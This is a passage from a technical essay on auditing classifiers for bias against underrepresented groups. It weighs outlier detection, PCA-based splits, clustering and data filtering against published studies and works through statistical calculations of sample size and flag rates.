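The results on raw data are mixed. Among 400 college applicants, there were 1.1 women for every man. In the most extreme 10% along the most skewed direction, there were 2 women for every man, or about 27 women out of 40. But in the most extreme 20%, there were 0.8 women for every man. The next 40 applicants must have included only about 9 women, which suggests that the 2-to-1 ratio was due in large part to chance.

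In census data, three of the five directions led to records in which women were overrepresented. In hospital data from people with diabetes, all five did, but women still made up so much less than half of the records that someone reading them might not have noticed the increase. In a simulation with 20 features, a related search found the minority when a linear classifier could separate the groups with over 80% accuracy, and failed when the groups overlapped heavily. A layer with 512 units would have far more directions to search.

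### The split that a shared projection fits worst

KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, divide a dataset into two groups, A and B, so that compressing everyone with the same PCA harms one group as much as possible relative to the other. If G is a group's table of data, GP its reconstruction from the shared components and Ĝ its best reconstruction from the same number of components of its own, the group's loss is

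loss(G) = ‖G − GP‖² − ‖G − Ĝ‖²,

and the method looks for the split that maximises

|loss(A)/|A| − loss(B)/|B||.

Trying every split is impossible, so the algorithm starts from two random seed groups, assigns the remaining records to them, and then moves single records from one group to the other whenever this widens the gap.

On data from 2,000 students, with 36 features and nine components, it produced groups of 1,258 and 742 students with average losses of 0.06 and 5.46, a gap of 5.40. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse split to avoid getting stuck, reached a gap of only 4.66.

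These numbers aren't enough to conclude that the shared components represent the 742 students badly. The algorithm as printed computes a different loss from the stated definition. It measures the squared distance between a group's two reconstructions, which can be large even when both are about equally accurate. The paper also reports that an adjusted projection reduced the loss from 2.20 to 0.13 for daytime students and from 1.06 to 0.13 for evening students. Under the stated definition, the two losses can't both fall, because ordinary PCA already minimises the two groups' total error.

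The groups also varied between runs, with a Jaccard similarity of typically about 0.55. Two random sets of 1,258 students would have a similarity of 0.46, and two random sets of 742 would have 0.23. The method also always returns a "minority", even if there is none worth finding, because every dataset has some split with the largest gap.

### How a set gets its name

With images, a person usually looks at the flagged set and describes it. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) clusters images by their activations in the last hidden layer and shows the person the clusters whose accuracy is below two thirds of the overall accuracy. Each image comes with a Grad-CAM heatmap, which marks the regions that most influenced the prediction. The tool also shows the nearest well-classified cluster beside each poorly classified cluster, so the person can look for differences.

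For a smile classifier trained on CelebA, one cluster contained faces with an object above the head, and the heatmaps highlighted the object instead of the mouth. In another network, one cluster consisted of images wrongly labelled "cup" that all contained a screen. Both descriptions are useful, but they identify objects in the images rather than groups of people.

Some clusters may also appear by chance. The smile classifier was 92% accurate, and the tool allows clusters of five images. Five images drawn at random would have about a 5% chance of including two or more errors, enough to put the set below the cut-off.

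For tabular data, a program can suggest a name for the group. KM and Jain score how much each feature contributes to each group's principal components. The scores for daytime or evening attendance differed most between the groups, followed by those for course, application order and gender.

They also use association rules of the form "if a student takes this course, the student is in group B". A rule's lift is the share of matching students who belong to the group, divided by the group's share of all students. Course appeared among the top single-feature rules for the disadvantaged group in 29 of 30 runs, but gender in only one. Rules combining gender and course appeared in ten runs, with a lift of about 1.3. If the group makes up 37% of students, that lift means that about 48% of the students who match the rule belong to the group, and more than half are in the other group.

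### When inspectors see the group they expect

An auditor could cite the feature scores to include gender in the students' description, or the single-feature rules to leave it out, so the choice may depend on whether the auditor is worried about gender.

Images leave even more room for interpretation. Krishnakumar and colleagues planted a bias in a smile classifier by training it on data in which black hair usually went with smiling. They found a cluster of people in hats among its failures and considered this consistent with the planted bias, because someone wearing a hat is unlikely to have the label "black hair". They may be right, but an inspector who didn't know about the planted bias would probably have reported a bias against hats.

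*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people use such tools, found that users formed different hypotheses from the same set of images. Even when a description fitted most images in a set, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted the description.

An inspector can also find a shared trait in a random set. Suppose portraits vary in 40 independent traits, each present in 30% of them. In a random sample of 25 portraits, at least one trait will appear in more than half about 50% of the time. The volunteers who spotted the light-coloured cats knew that the low-scoring images showed something rare, so they had a reason to keep looking until they found a trait.

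A better procedure is to mix random sets in with the flagged ones and have several people describe each set independently, without knowing which sets are random. The auditor should then test each description on new samples. If the description is "people in hats", the auditor collects new portraits of people with and without hats and compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. This also catches descriptions that are true of the flagged set but unrelated to the errors.

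### Four responses to flagged cases

The best response depends on whether the flagged cases are rare or simply wrong, which an outlier score can't tell.

| Response | Effect on a correctly labelled minority case | Effect on a mislabelled case |
|---|---|---|
| Collect similar cases | It becomes less rare | It stays, and may lead to a pointless search for more |
| Upsample | It counts several times | It counts several times |
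| Send it to a person | It gets an individual decision | The person can correct it |
| Delete it | The network no longer learns from it | The network no longer learns from it |

Collecting more data is the only one of the four that requires naming the group, because the developer has to know what to collect. A wrong name wastes the effort, and even with the right name, more data may not help much. For instance, adding pictures of light-coloured cats removed most of the flags but hardly any of the errors on cats.

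Poor labelling can also carry over to the new data. In MURA, the labels marked only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease as abnormal, according to the radiologist who rechecked them. If the developer had the new X-rays labelled in the same way, the network would train on more of the same mistakes.

### Why upsampling fails on mislabelled cases

Upsampling is attractive because it doesn't require naming the group. *Just Train Twice* (2021) repeats every training case that a first network misclassified, and MoDAD repeats its outliers. But a network also tends to misclassify cases whose labels are wrong, so *Just Train Twice* can repeat those too.

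Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, including 50 correctly labelled minority images and 20 majority images with wrong labels. The first network's predictions disagree with the labels of 40 minority images and all 20 mislabelled ones. If the developer then includes each of these 60 images 20 times when training a second network, the training set grows to 2,140 images and the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 19%. With 100 mislabelled images instead of 20, the share rises from 10% to 55%. Repeating corrupt images causes a similar problem, since the network trains on the same blurred or damaged picture many times and may memorise it.

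The usual remedies for wrong labels conflict with the method. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) notes that methods for noisy labels trust samples with a low loss, whereas methods for helping minorities rely on those with a high loss. Discarding high-loss samples as mislabelled would therefore remove much of what the minority methods need. According to *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), simple corrections that make ordinary training robust to wrong labels don't help these two-stage methods.

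Minorities also benefit less from training methods designed to tolerate label errors. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested such methods on images with an artificial minority of 30%. The match between the network's confidence and its accuracy stayed close for the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but worsened for the minority even at low error rates.

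Naming the group first largely avoids the problem. If the developer gives extra weight to all 50 minority images instead of to the network's errors, wrong labels are only as common among the weighted images as in the whole group. This approach fails only if the group's labels are especially poor, as they were for degenerative disease.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and have people decide the difficult cases. Upendran Nair and Rattani (2025), in *Demographic bias mitigation at test-time using uncertainty estimation and human–machine partnership*, tested this with gender and smile classifiers. They use "outliers" to mean cases the classifier is uncertain about, not isolated points.

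One of their methods flags a face if its embedding in the last hidden layer is about equally far from the average embeddings of the two classes. The method also requires the ratio of the highest to the second-highest predicted probability to pass a threshold, but the published threshold of 0.11 excludes nothing because this ratio can't be below 1. Another method flags a face if the classifier disagrees with the combined vote of several smaller networks. Across three face collections, the first method sent 4% of faces to an analyst and the other sent 5.7%. Three more methods sent between 6% and 15%.

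For gender classification on FairFace, which covers seven ethnic groups, average accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.4% with the embedding method and to 96.5% with the vote. Black women had the lowest accuracy of any group in any of the four test batches, at 80.2%. This rose to 89.8% with the embedding method and 90.9% with the vote.

These figures are upper limits because the study assumed that analysts always give the correct answer. They measure the share of the classifier's errors that each method flagged, about a quarter for the embedding method and just over half for the vote. The embedding method misses errors that the classifier makes confidently, as does selecting images with class scores near zero.

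Retraining on the analysts' answers helped much less, so human review mainly helped the people whose pictures an analyst looked at. After the first round with the embedding method, accuracy on the next batch was 92.9%, slightly below the original classifier's 93.4%, and the standard deviation between the demographic groups rose from 3.0 to 4.1 points. The second and third rounds improved on the original classifier, but by only about half a point of accuracy or less.

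### Deleting outliers as noise

Many data-cleaning programs treat outliers as errors and remove them. If the developer deleted the 80 flagged portraits from the invented test set, 20 of the 50 minority portraits would remain, compared with 900 of the other 950. The minority's share would fall from 5% to 2.2%. *Picket* (2020) measures this harm by comparing the share of correct records that remain in each group after cleaning, here 40% and 95%. Deleting flagged samples from a training set in the same way would leave the next network with even fewer examples of the people the current one already handles badly.

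Developers who build large datasets of images and captions from the web often discard pairs that don't seem to match. They embed each image and caption with CLIP and keep the pair only if the cosine similarity is above a threshold. Unlike outlier detection, this method doesn't look for isolated points, but it also treats an unusual score as a sign of poor quality.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues audited this filter in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), running it on 12.8 million pairs, of which it kept 30%. The collection had no demographic labels, so they used Amazon's face analysis software to estimate gender in about 11,000 pictures of a single face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter also removed captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words.

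The effect on languages was larger. English captions made up 35.5% of the unfiltered data, and 48% of them passed the filter. Since only 30% of all pairs passed, English must have made up about 57% of the filtered data. Hong and colleagues expected this, because CLIP learned from English captions.

Smaller groups did not always lose more. When the researchers sorted faces by their similarity to a reference collection with known ethnicities, the filter kept pictures in the Black category most often and those in the Asian category least often. The White category, by far the largest, had the third-highest retention rate of the four. The categories are estimates, and some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions, so the audit can't show that the people themselves affect CLIP's output. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses the filtered data still trains on the altered mix.

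Such changes can affect the model without lowering its benchmark scores. *FineVision* (2025) cites evidence that keeping only English pairs made a model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups while improving its results on Western-centred benchmarks.

Testing a filter on artificial pictures can mislead too. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of programs that score image quality, found that simple tests with synthetic images gave the wrong direction and size for the bias. Keeping the rejected cases and inspecting a sample of them is safer. Hong and colleagues could measure what the filter removed only because they had access to the unfiltered collection.

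## Whether the outliers belong to protected groups

Suppose an auditor has embeddings for 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to an ethnic minority, and flags the 500 most unusual points. Suppose also that the detector flags members of the minority at three times the rate of everyone else. If everyone else's flag rate is r, then

500 × 3r + 9,500 × r = 500,

so r is about 4.5% and the minority's flag rate is about 13.6%. The flagged set contains about 68 members of the minority and 432 other people. Precision and recall are both about 14%, and they are equal only because the flagged set happens to be the same size as the minority.

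More generally, if a group makes up a share q of the data and its flag rate is R times everyone else's, its share of the flagged cases is

qR / (qR + 1 − q).

| Group's share of the data | R = 1.2 | R = 3 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 13.6% | 34.5% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 42.9% | 71.4% |

If a group makes up 5% of the data, R has to reach 19 before half of the flagged people belong to it. In the invented test set of 1,000 portraits, R was about 11, so precision was only 37.5%. An auditor's ability to recognise a real group among the outliers therefore depends heavily on the size of R in practice, which few researchers have measured for protected groups.

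### Two deep detectors on 63,233 faces

Livanos and Davidson (2024) made the broadest measurement, in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*. They ran two outlier detectors on 50,000 portraits from CelebA and about 13,000 from LFW. The first, an autoencoder, scores each picture by its reconstruction error. The second, deep SVDD (support vector data description), trains a network φ to map all the pictures close to a single point c, and scores each picture x by its squared distance from that point, ‖φ(x) − c‖².

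Neither detector used the hidden layers of a classifier. Deep SVDD scores embeddings, but its network is trained only to place portraits close together, whereas a smile classifier is trained to separate them by expression.

The two collections have 111 tags between them, such as "male", "Asian" and "wearing hat". With two detectors, this gave 222 disparate impact ratios, each the median of five training runs. Livanos and Davidson define the ratio as R or 1/R, whichever is larger, so it can't fall below 1. A ratio of 1.5 for "male" could mean that the detector flagged men more often or women more often.

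Livanos and Davidson report that over 70% of the ratios were below 1.2 and conclude that the detectors are fair to most groups. But 46 of the 80 ratios for CelebA are above 1.2, compared with about one in six for LFW. They suggest that because CelebA mostly shows people from film, television and music, a detector trained on it learns to treat a narrower range of faces as normal.

A tag's ratio could also vary widely with the detector. On CelebA, the ratio for beards was 3.24 with the autoencoder and 1.27 with deep SVDD. On LFW, it was below 1.1 with both. If both detectors overflagged beards on CelebA, the formula implies that about 40% of the faces flagged by the autoencoder had one, and only about 20% of those flagged by deep SVDD, compared with 17% of all CelebA faces. An auditor would probably notice the difference with the autoencoder.

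According to the paper, under 2% of the groups were treated unequally by both detectors on both collections. It lists people tagged "chubby", "double chin" and "wearing hat". Even this seems too many, because in the detailed results the ratio for "double chin" is only 1.01 and 1.02 on LFW, and the other two tags each have at least one ratio below 1.2. The LFW results need some caution, because one table implies that about 5% of people wore hats and the other that about half did. One of the tables probably has a misplaced row, although their rows for gender and ethnicity agree.

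Most of these tags have little to do with discrimination law. The ratios for gender, age and ethnicity were as follows:

| Tag | Collection | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | CelebA | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Male | LFW | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Young | CelebA | 2.0 | 1.09 |
| Senior | LFW | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| Black | LFW | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Asian | LFW | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| White | LFW | 1.13 | 1.00 |

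Age stood out with the autoencoder but not with deep SVDD. For ethnicity, the highest ratio was 1.35. Black people make up about 4.3% of LFW, so even if deep SVDD overflagged them at that ratio, they would be about 5.7% of the flagged faces. Someone looking through those faces would probably not notice the difference. With the same detector, the ratio for hats on CelebA was 5.04, enough to raise the share of people wearing them from about 5% of the dataset to 21% of the flagged faces.

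The ethnicity results are hard to interpret without the direction of the ratios. Deep SVDD flagged white people and everyone else at almost the same rate, although the ratios for Black and Asian people were 1.35 and 1.23. The detector may have flagged one of these two groups too often and the other too rarely, so that the differences cancelled out.

### Four possible causes

Livanos and Davidson proposed four reasons why a detector might treat a group unequally:

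- The group's pictures are hard to compress. They measured this by comparing the autoencoder's average error for the group with its error for everyone else.
- The group is rare. They measured this by how far the tag is from an even split.
- The group's pictures vary in ways that are irrelevant to the face, such as the background. They measured this by the share of the autoencoder's error that lies outside the face.
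- The tag itself is unreliable, so some people counted as members don't belong to the group.

They expected the last three to make pictures hard to compress, and poor compression to cause the unequal flag rates. Across the tags, Livanos and Davidson found these correlations with the disparate impact ratio:

| Proposed cause | Correlations for the two detectors |
|---|---|
| Hard to compress | 0.57 and 0.52 |
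| Irrelevant variation | 0.34 and 0.47 |
| Unreliable tag | 0.26 and 0.33 |
| Rarity | 0.22 and 0.25 |

Rarity, the cause that matters most to an auditor looking for underrepresented people, had the weakest correlation. Even that correlation may be too high, because chance affects small groups more and the ratio can't fall below 1. Suppose a detector flagged 500 of 10,000 portraits at random. A group of 2% would have 10 flagged members on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so its ratio would typically be around 1.3. For a group that makes up half of the data, the typical ratio would be about 1.07. Rarity would then correlate with the ratio even though the flags were random. Taking the median of five runs reduces this effect but may not remove it.

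The correlation between compression and unequal flagging is partly a result of how the autoencoder scores outliers. Its outlier score is its compression error, so a group with a high average error will usually have a high flag rate. Deep SVDD's correlation of 0.52 is more informative because Deep SVDD doesn't score pictures by reconstructing them.

The paper also claims that, for almost every group, at least one of the four causes explains the ratio. To test this, Livanos and Davidson fitted a separate trend line for each cause and picked whichever line came closest for each tag. Four lines will come close to most points even if none of them describes a real cause. The researchers partly addressed this problem by repeating the procedure 10,000 times on random data with similar correlations. The random data never matched the real fit for the autoencoder and matched it only five times for deep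 SVDD. This is reasonable evidence that the causes complement each other, but it doesn't let us predict which groups a detector will flag.

### Men and people of colour in CelebA

An earlier experiment looked more worrying. Zhang and Davidson (2020), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained deep SVDD only on CelebA faces labelled "attractive" and used it to detect faces without that label. Men made up a fifth of the 20,000 training faces but half of the test faces. Of the 2,000 test faces the detector flagged, 1,146 showed men and 854 women, a ratio of 1.34.

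This ratio of 75% fails the 80% rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. When Zhang and Davidson trained the detector on 4,000 faces of each gender, the result satisfied the rule, so underrepresentation seems to have contributed to the disparity. Even with the original training data, however, outlier detection did not find men easily, since they made up only 57% of the flagged faces in a test set that was half male.

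The evidence about ethnicity is much weaker. CelebA has no ethnicity labels, so Zhang and Davidson judged by eye that the 32 most normal faces were mostly white and that many of the 32 most abnormal ones were Black. Livanos and Davidson later described this as men of colour being far more likely to be outliers, but neither paper measured ethnicity in CelebA. The gender difference in such a small set could also be due to chance, since 20 of the 32 most abnormal faces were male, and a random draw of 32 from a balanced set would contain at least 20 men about 11% of the time.

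Human labellers decided which faces counted as attractive, and the detector learned what was normal from their choices. If the labellers applied the label less often to Black people or to men, the detector would reproduce that preference. An auditor could avoid this problem by fitting a detector to all the embeddings in a class.

Checking one trait at a time can also miss a disparity. Davidson and Ravi, in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection*, give an example with eight people, four of whom are outliers. Half of the outliers are men and half are married, and the same is true of the other four people. But all the outliers are married men or unmarried women, and none of the others are. BFFHQ has a similar pattern because its bias-conflicting faces are old women and young men.

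Davidson and Ravi search for sets of protected traits that distinguish the outliers from everyone else. They tested five standard detectors, including LOF, on census data. No set of traits covered every outlier while excluding everyone else, but using looser criteria, they concluded that the detectors were unfair. Their data had 36 possible trait values, which can form about 69 billion sets. A search among so many sets will almost certainly find some that fit the outliers well by chance. Davidson and Ravi therefore ask a human expert to judge each result, but the expert would also need to check it on new data.

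### Unusual records in tables

If outliers in tabular data mostly came from disadvantaged groups, an auditor could use them as a rough guide to finding those groups, even without embeddings. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on five research datasets in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*. They checked whether the records flagged by common error-detection methods, including outlier detectors, came disproportionately from groups defined by sex, race or age.

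Some specific problems were related to group membership. For example, records of people from historically disadvantaged groups had more missing values. But poor data quality in general was not related to group membership, so an auditor who knows only that a record looks wrong can infer little about which group the person belongs to.

Cleaning can still harm a group without such a general pattern. Guha and colleagues found that automated cleaning can make a model's decisions less fair.

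### Patients left out of the training data

A detector is most likely to find a group when its reference data contains none of the group's members, because the members then can't mask one another. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this with two large collections of intensive-care records. They trained models to predict from a patient's first 48 hours whether the patient would die in hospital. In each test, they removed one group from the training data and measured how well various scores separated that group from the remaining patients.

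The groups included white patients, Black patients, patients of one gender, newborns, emergency admissions and people with particular diagnoses. Most of the scores measured how uncertain a model was about its prediction. The other two came from two density models, an autoencoder and a probabilistic version of PCA, which modelled the patients' features directly. These features were 588 summaries of measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure, rather than activations.

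Newborns were the only group the models could detect. All the models failed on every other group, including those defined by ethnicity and gender. The density models did somewhat better than the uncertainty scores, but they also performed poorly on many groups.

The density models could detect extreme values and a change of data source, but not most groups of patients. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a randomly chosen feature by factors of 10 to 10,000, the autoencoder and the PCA model detected the corrupted records, while most of the uncertainty scores did worse than guessing. The density models were also the best at identifying records from the other collection.

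Many features differed significantly between the withheld groups and the other patients, but significance is a poor guide here because even a tiny difference can be significant in a large dataset. Suppose a feature's average differs by 0.1 standard deviations between 2,000 patients in a group and 13,000 others. The difference is highly significant, with a t-statistic of about 4, but even someone who knew to use that feature could separate the groups with an AUROC of only 0.53. Ulmer and colleagues likewise suggest that the withheld patients were interspersed with the others.

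*Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a later benchmark for recognising unfamiliar patients in medical tables, includes detectors that work on a network's hidden features. In one set of four comparisons, a detector based on nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.63, and one based on Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.62. Using hidden features instead of raw data was therefore not enough to make these detectors reliable.

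In these tests, the withheld group has no influence on the network. In most audits, however, the training data contains some of the group's members, which may lead the network to learn features that distinguish the group or to treat it like everyone else. Those members are also part of the detector's reference data, which usually makes them harder to flag.

### The Dutch clusters and migration background

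The re-audit of the Dutch student grants had a better result. Holstege and colleagues, who used clustering instead of an outlier detector, divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. They then used figures from the national statistics office to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background:

| Cluster | Share of students | Scored as high risk | Non-European migration background |
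|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 50% | 41% |

These figures imply that about 19% of all the students had a non-European migration background. If an auditor treated cluster 3 as the flagged set, precision would be 41% and recall about 35%. Students with this background were about three times as likely as others to be in the cluster, the same ratio as in the invented example of 10,000 people. Precision is three times as high as in that example because the group makes up a much larger share of the population.

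The statistics office supplied only aggregated counts, so nobody had to record any individual student's background. These counts were enough because the risk score used only three characteristics, each with a few categories. There were 160 possible combinations, and all students with the same combination were in the same cluster. Holstege and colleagues could therefore average the share of students with a migration background across the combinations in each cluster. A similar calculation would be impossible for 512 activations, because almost every person would have a unique combination.

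To avoid finding a difference by chance, they formed the clusters using 80% of the data and compared the rates of high-risk scores on the other 20%. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. In simulations without any real bias, the two steps together prevented false discoveries. The audit reached a similar conclusion with data from 2019.

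However, the task was easier than an audit of a neural network. The clustering used the same three characteristics as the rule that produced the scores, so it was almost certain to find students whom the rule scored highly. The more informative result was that those students tended to have a migration background, because type of education and distance from the parents' home are related to it. An auditor of a smile classifier doesn't know which features the network uses and has no such short list of characteristics to start from.

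Cluster 3 also leaves out most of the people affected by the disparity, since about 65% of the students with a non-European migration background were in the other two clusters. An auditor who described the disadvantaged group only as vocational students living near their parents would miss them.

### From rarity to harm

An audit by outlier detection assumes that rare groups are the ones a model harms. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this assumption by adding three kinds of bias to training data and measuring discrimination on unaltered test data. They used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, and repeated each experiment ten times.

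They created underrepresentation by removing some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and label bias by changing a share f of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The third bias came from proxies, which are features that reveal group membership indirectly. They measured proxy strength by how well a separate classifier could predict the group from the other features, and varied it by adding or removing features.

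One of their measures of discrimination compares people who deserve a favourable outcome. As Ceccon and colleagues define it,

EO = P(favourable prediction | advantaged group, favourable true label) − P(favourable prediction | disadvantaged group, favourable true label).

If a lender's model approves 90% of creditworthy majority applicants and 72% of creditworthy minority applicants, EO is 18 percentage points.

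Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while combinations of label bias and proxies could be far more harmful. This is plausible because a model trained only on the majority can still make good predictions for the minority if creditworthy people in both groups have similar incomes and repayment histories. But if loan officers wrongly recorded 20% of the minority's creditworthy applicants as bad risks, the model learns from those mistakes. It can apply them specifically to the minority only if other features, such as postcode, reveal who belongs to it.

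An outlier detector would probably miss this kind of harm. A model that has learned the biased labels predicts them correctly, so the rejected applicants don't appear as errors. Their embeddings may lie among those of other rejected applicants, in which case they wouldn't stand out as outliers either. The fault is in the labels, and comparing embeddings gives an auditor no independent record of who was creditworthy.

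The disadvantaged groups in these datasets also made up between 11% and 52% of the data, so they were not especially rare. If a group makes up 40% of the data, flagging the most unusual 5% of people gives a recall of at most 12.5%.

Rarity may still cause harm. In the experiment with bird photographs, removing 90% of the training images for some species made the network much worse at recognising them. To recognise a rare species, the network needs features that it may not learn from photographs of other species. Most of Ceccon and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, are tables in which the same few features may predict the outcome for everyone. Underrepresentation is therefore likely to matter more for a face or skin-disease classifier than for a credit model, although their experiments included two image collections.

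When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the training data from the intensive-care records, the models predicted deaths among emergency patients with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients in general. Uncertainty and density scores were barely better than guessing at recognising emergency patients as unfamiliar, so a doctor would have received worse predictions for them without any warning.

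### How to settle the matter for one system

The ratio varies so much between detectors and datasets that an auditor can't assume a result from CelebA will hold for another system. The auditor can measure the ratio for that system with a modest number of labels.

Suppose a developer suspects that a face classifier's outliers contain too many people from one ethnic group, and knows that the group makes up 5% of the collection. The auditor draws a random sample of the flagged portraits and has people label the ethnicity of each face without knowing why it was chosen. If p₀ is the group's share of the collection and p₁ the share the auditor wants to be able to detect among the flagged portraits, the required sample is about

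n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 13.6%, the threefold disparity from the start of the section, n is about 70. In a sample of 70, the auditor would expect 3 or 4 members of the group if there is no disparity and 9 or 10 if there is. With no disparity, the sample would contain eight or more only about 2% of the time.

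The sample must be random. If the auditor labels only the 70 portraits with the highest outlier scores, the result may not hold for the rest of the flagged set.

The number of labels grows if the auditor has less information or is looking for a smaller effect:

| Situation | Portraits to label |
|---|---|
| Threefold disparity, one trait, known share of 5% | About 70 flagged |
| The same, but testing 20 traits | About 120 flagged |
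| The same, with one trait but an unknown share | About 180 flagged and 180 from the whole collection |
| Ratio of 1.35, one trait, known share of 4.3% | About 1,800 flagged |

An auditor who tests 20 independent traits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor tests each trait at 0.25% instead, which keeps that chance below 5% but requires a larger sample. If the idea for a trait came from the flagged portraits, the auditor should test it on new portraits.

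The share p₀ has to be the group's share of the collection. If 12% of a country's population belongs to a group but only 5% of the portraits show its members, a flagged set in which 12% of the portraits show members would be a sign of overflagging. When nobody knows the group's share of the collection, the auditor can estimate it by labelling portraits drawn at random from the whole collection. That sample also shows how many members the auditor would have found by flagging at random.

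The last row of the table corresponds to the ratio for Black people in LFW. Flagging 5% of LFW would produce only about 660 portraits, too few to detect such a ratio reliably even if the auditor labelled all of them. An ordinary audit may therefore be unable to establish a real disparity of this size.

Doing better than random flagging is a low standard. If the auditor has the correct class labels, they should also check group membership in a random sample of the portraits the classifier gets wrong. If, say, 20% of those belong to the group, compared with 13.6% of the outliers, the auditor would do better to inspect the errors instead of the outliers. The detector is more useful if it also finds members among correctly classified portraits, or if the class labels are missing.

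To find out whether the classifier also harms the group, the auditor has to compare error rates, or rates of unfavourable decisions, between members and non-members. Distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 10% requires about 200 members and 200 non-members. If the group makes up 5% of the data, the auditor would have to label about 4,000 randomly chosen portraits to find 200 members. They would have to label only about 1,500 from the flagged set, but the classifier may make more mistakes on flagged members than on the group's other members, so the flagged members' error rate could exaggerate the harm to the group as a whole.

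If the people are identifiable and a public body already holds the relevant records, the auditor may not need to label anyone. A statistics office could match the flagged people to its records and return only the number who belong to each group, among those flagged and in the whole dataset. It could also count errors separately for members and non-members. The auditor would then have both comparisons without learning anyone's ethnicity.
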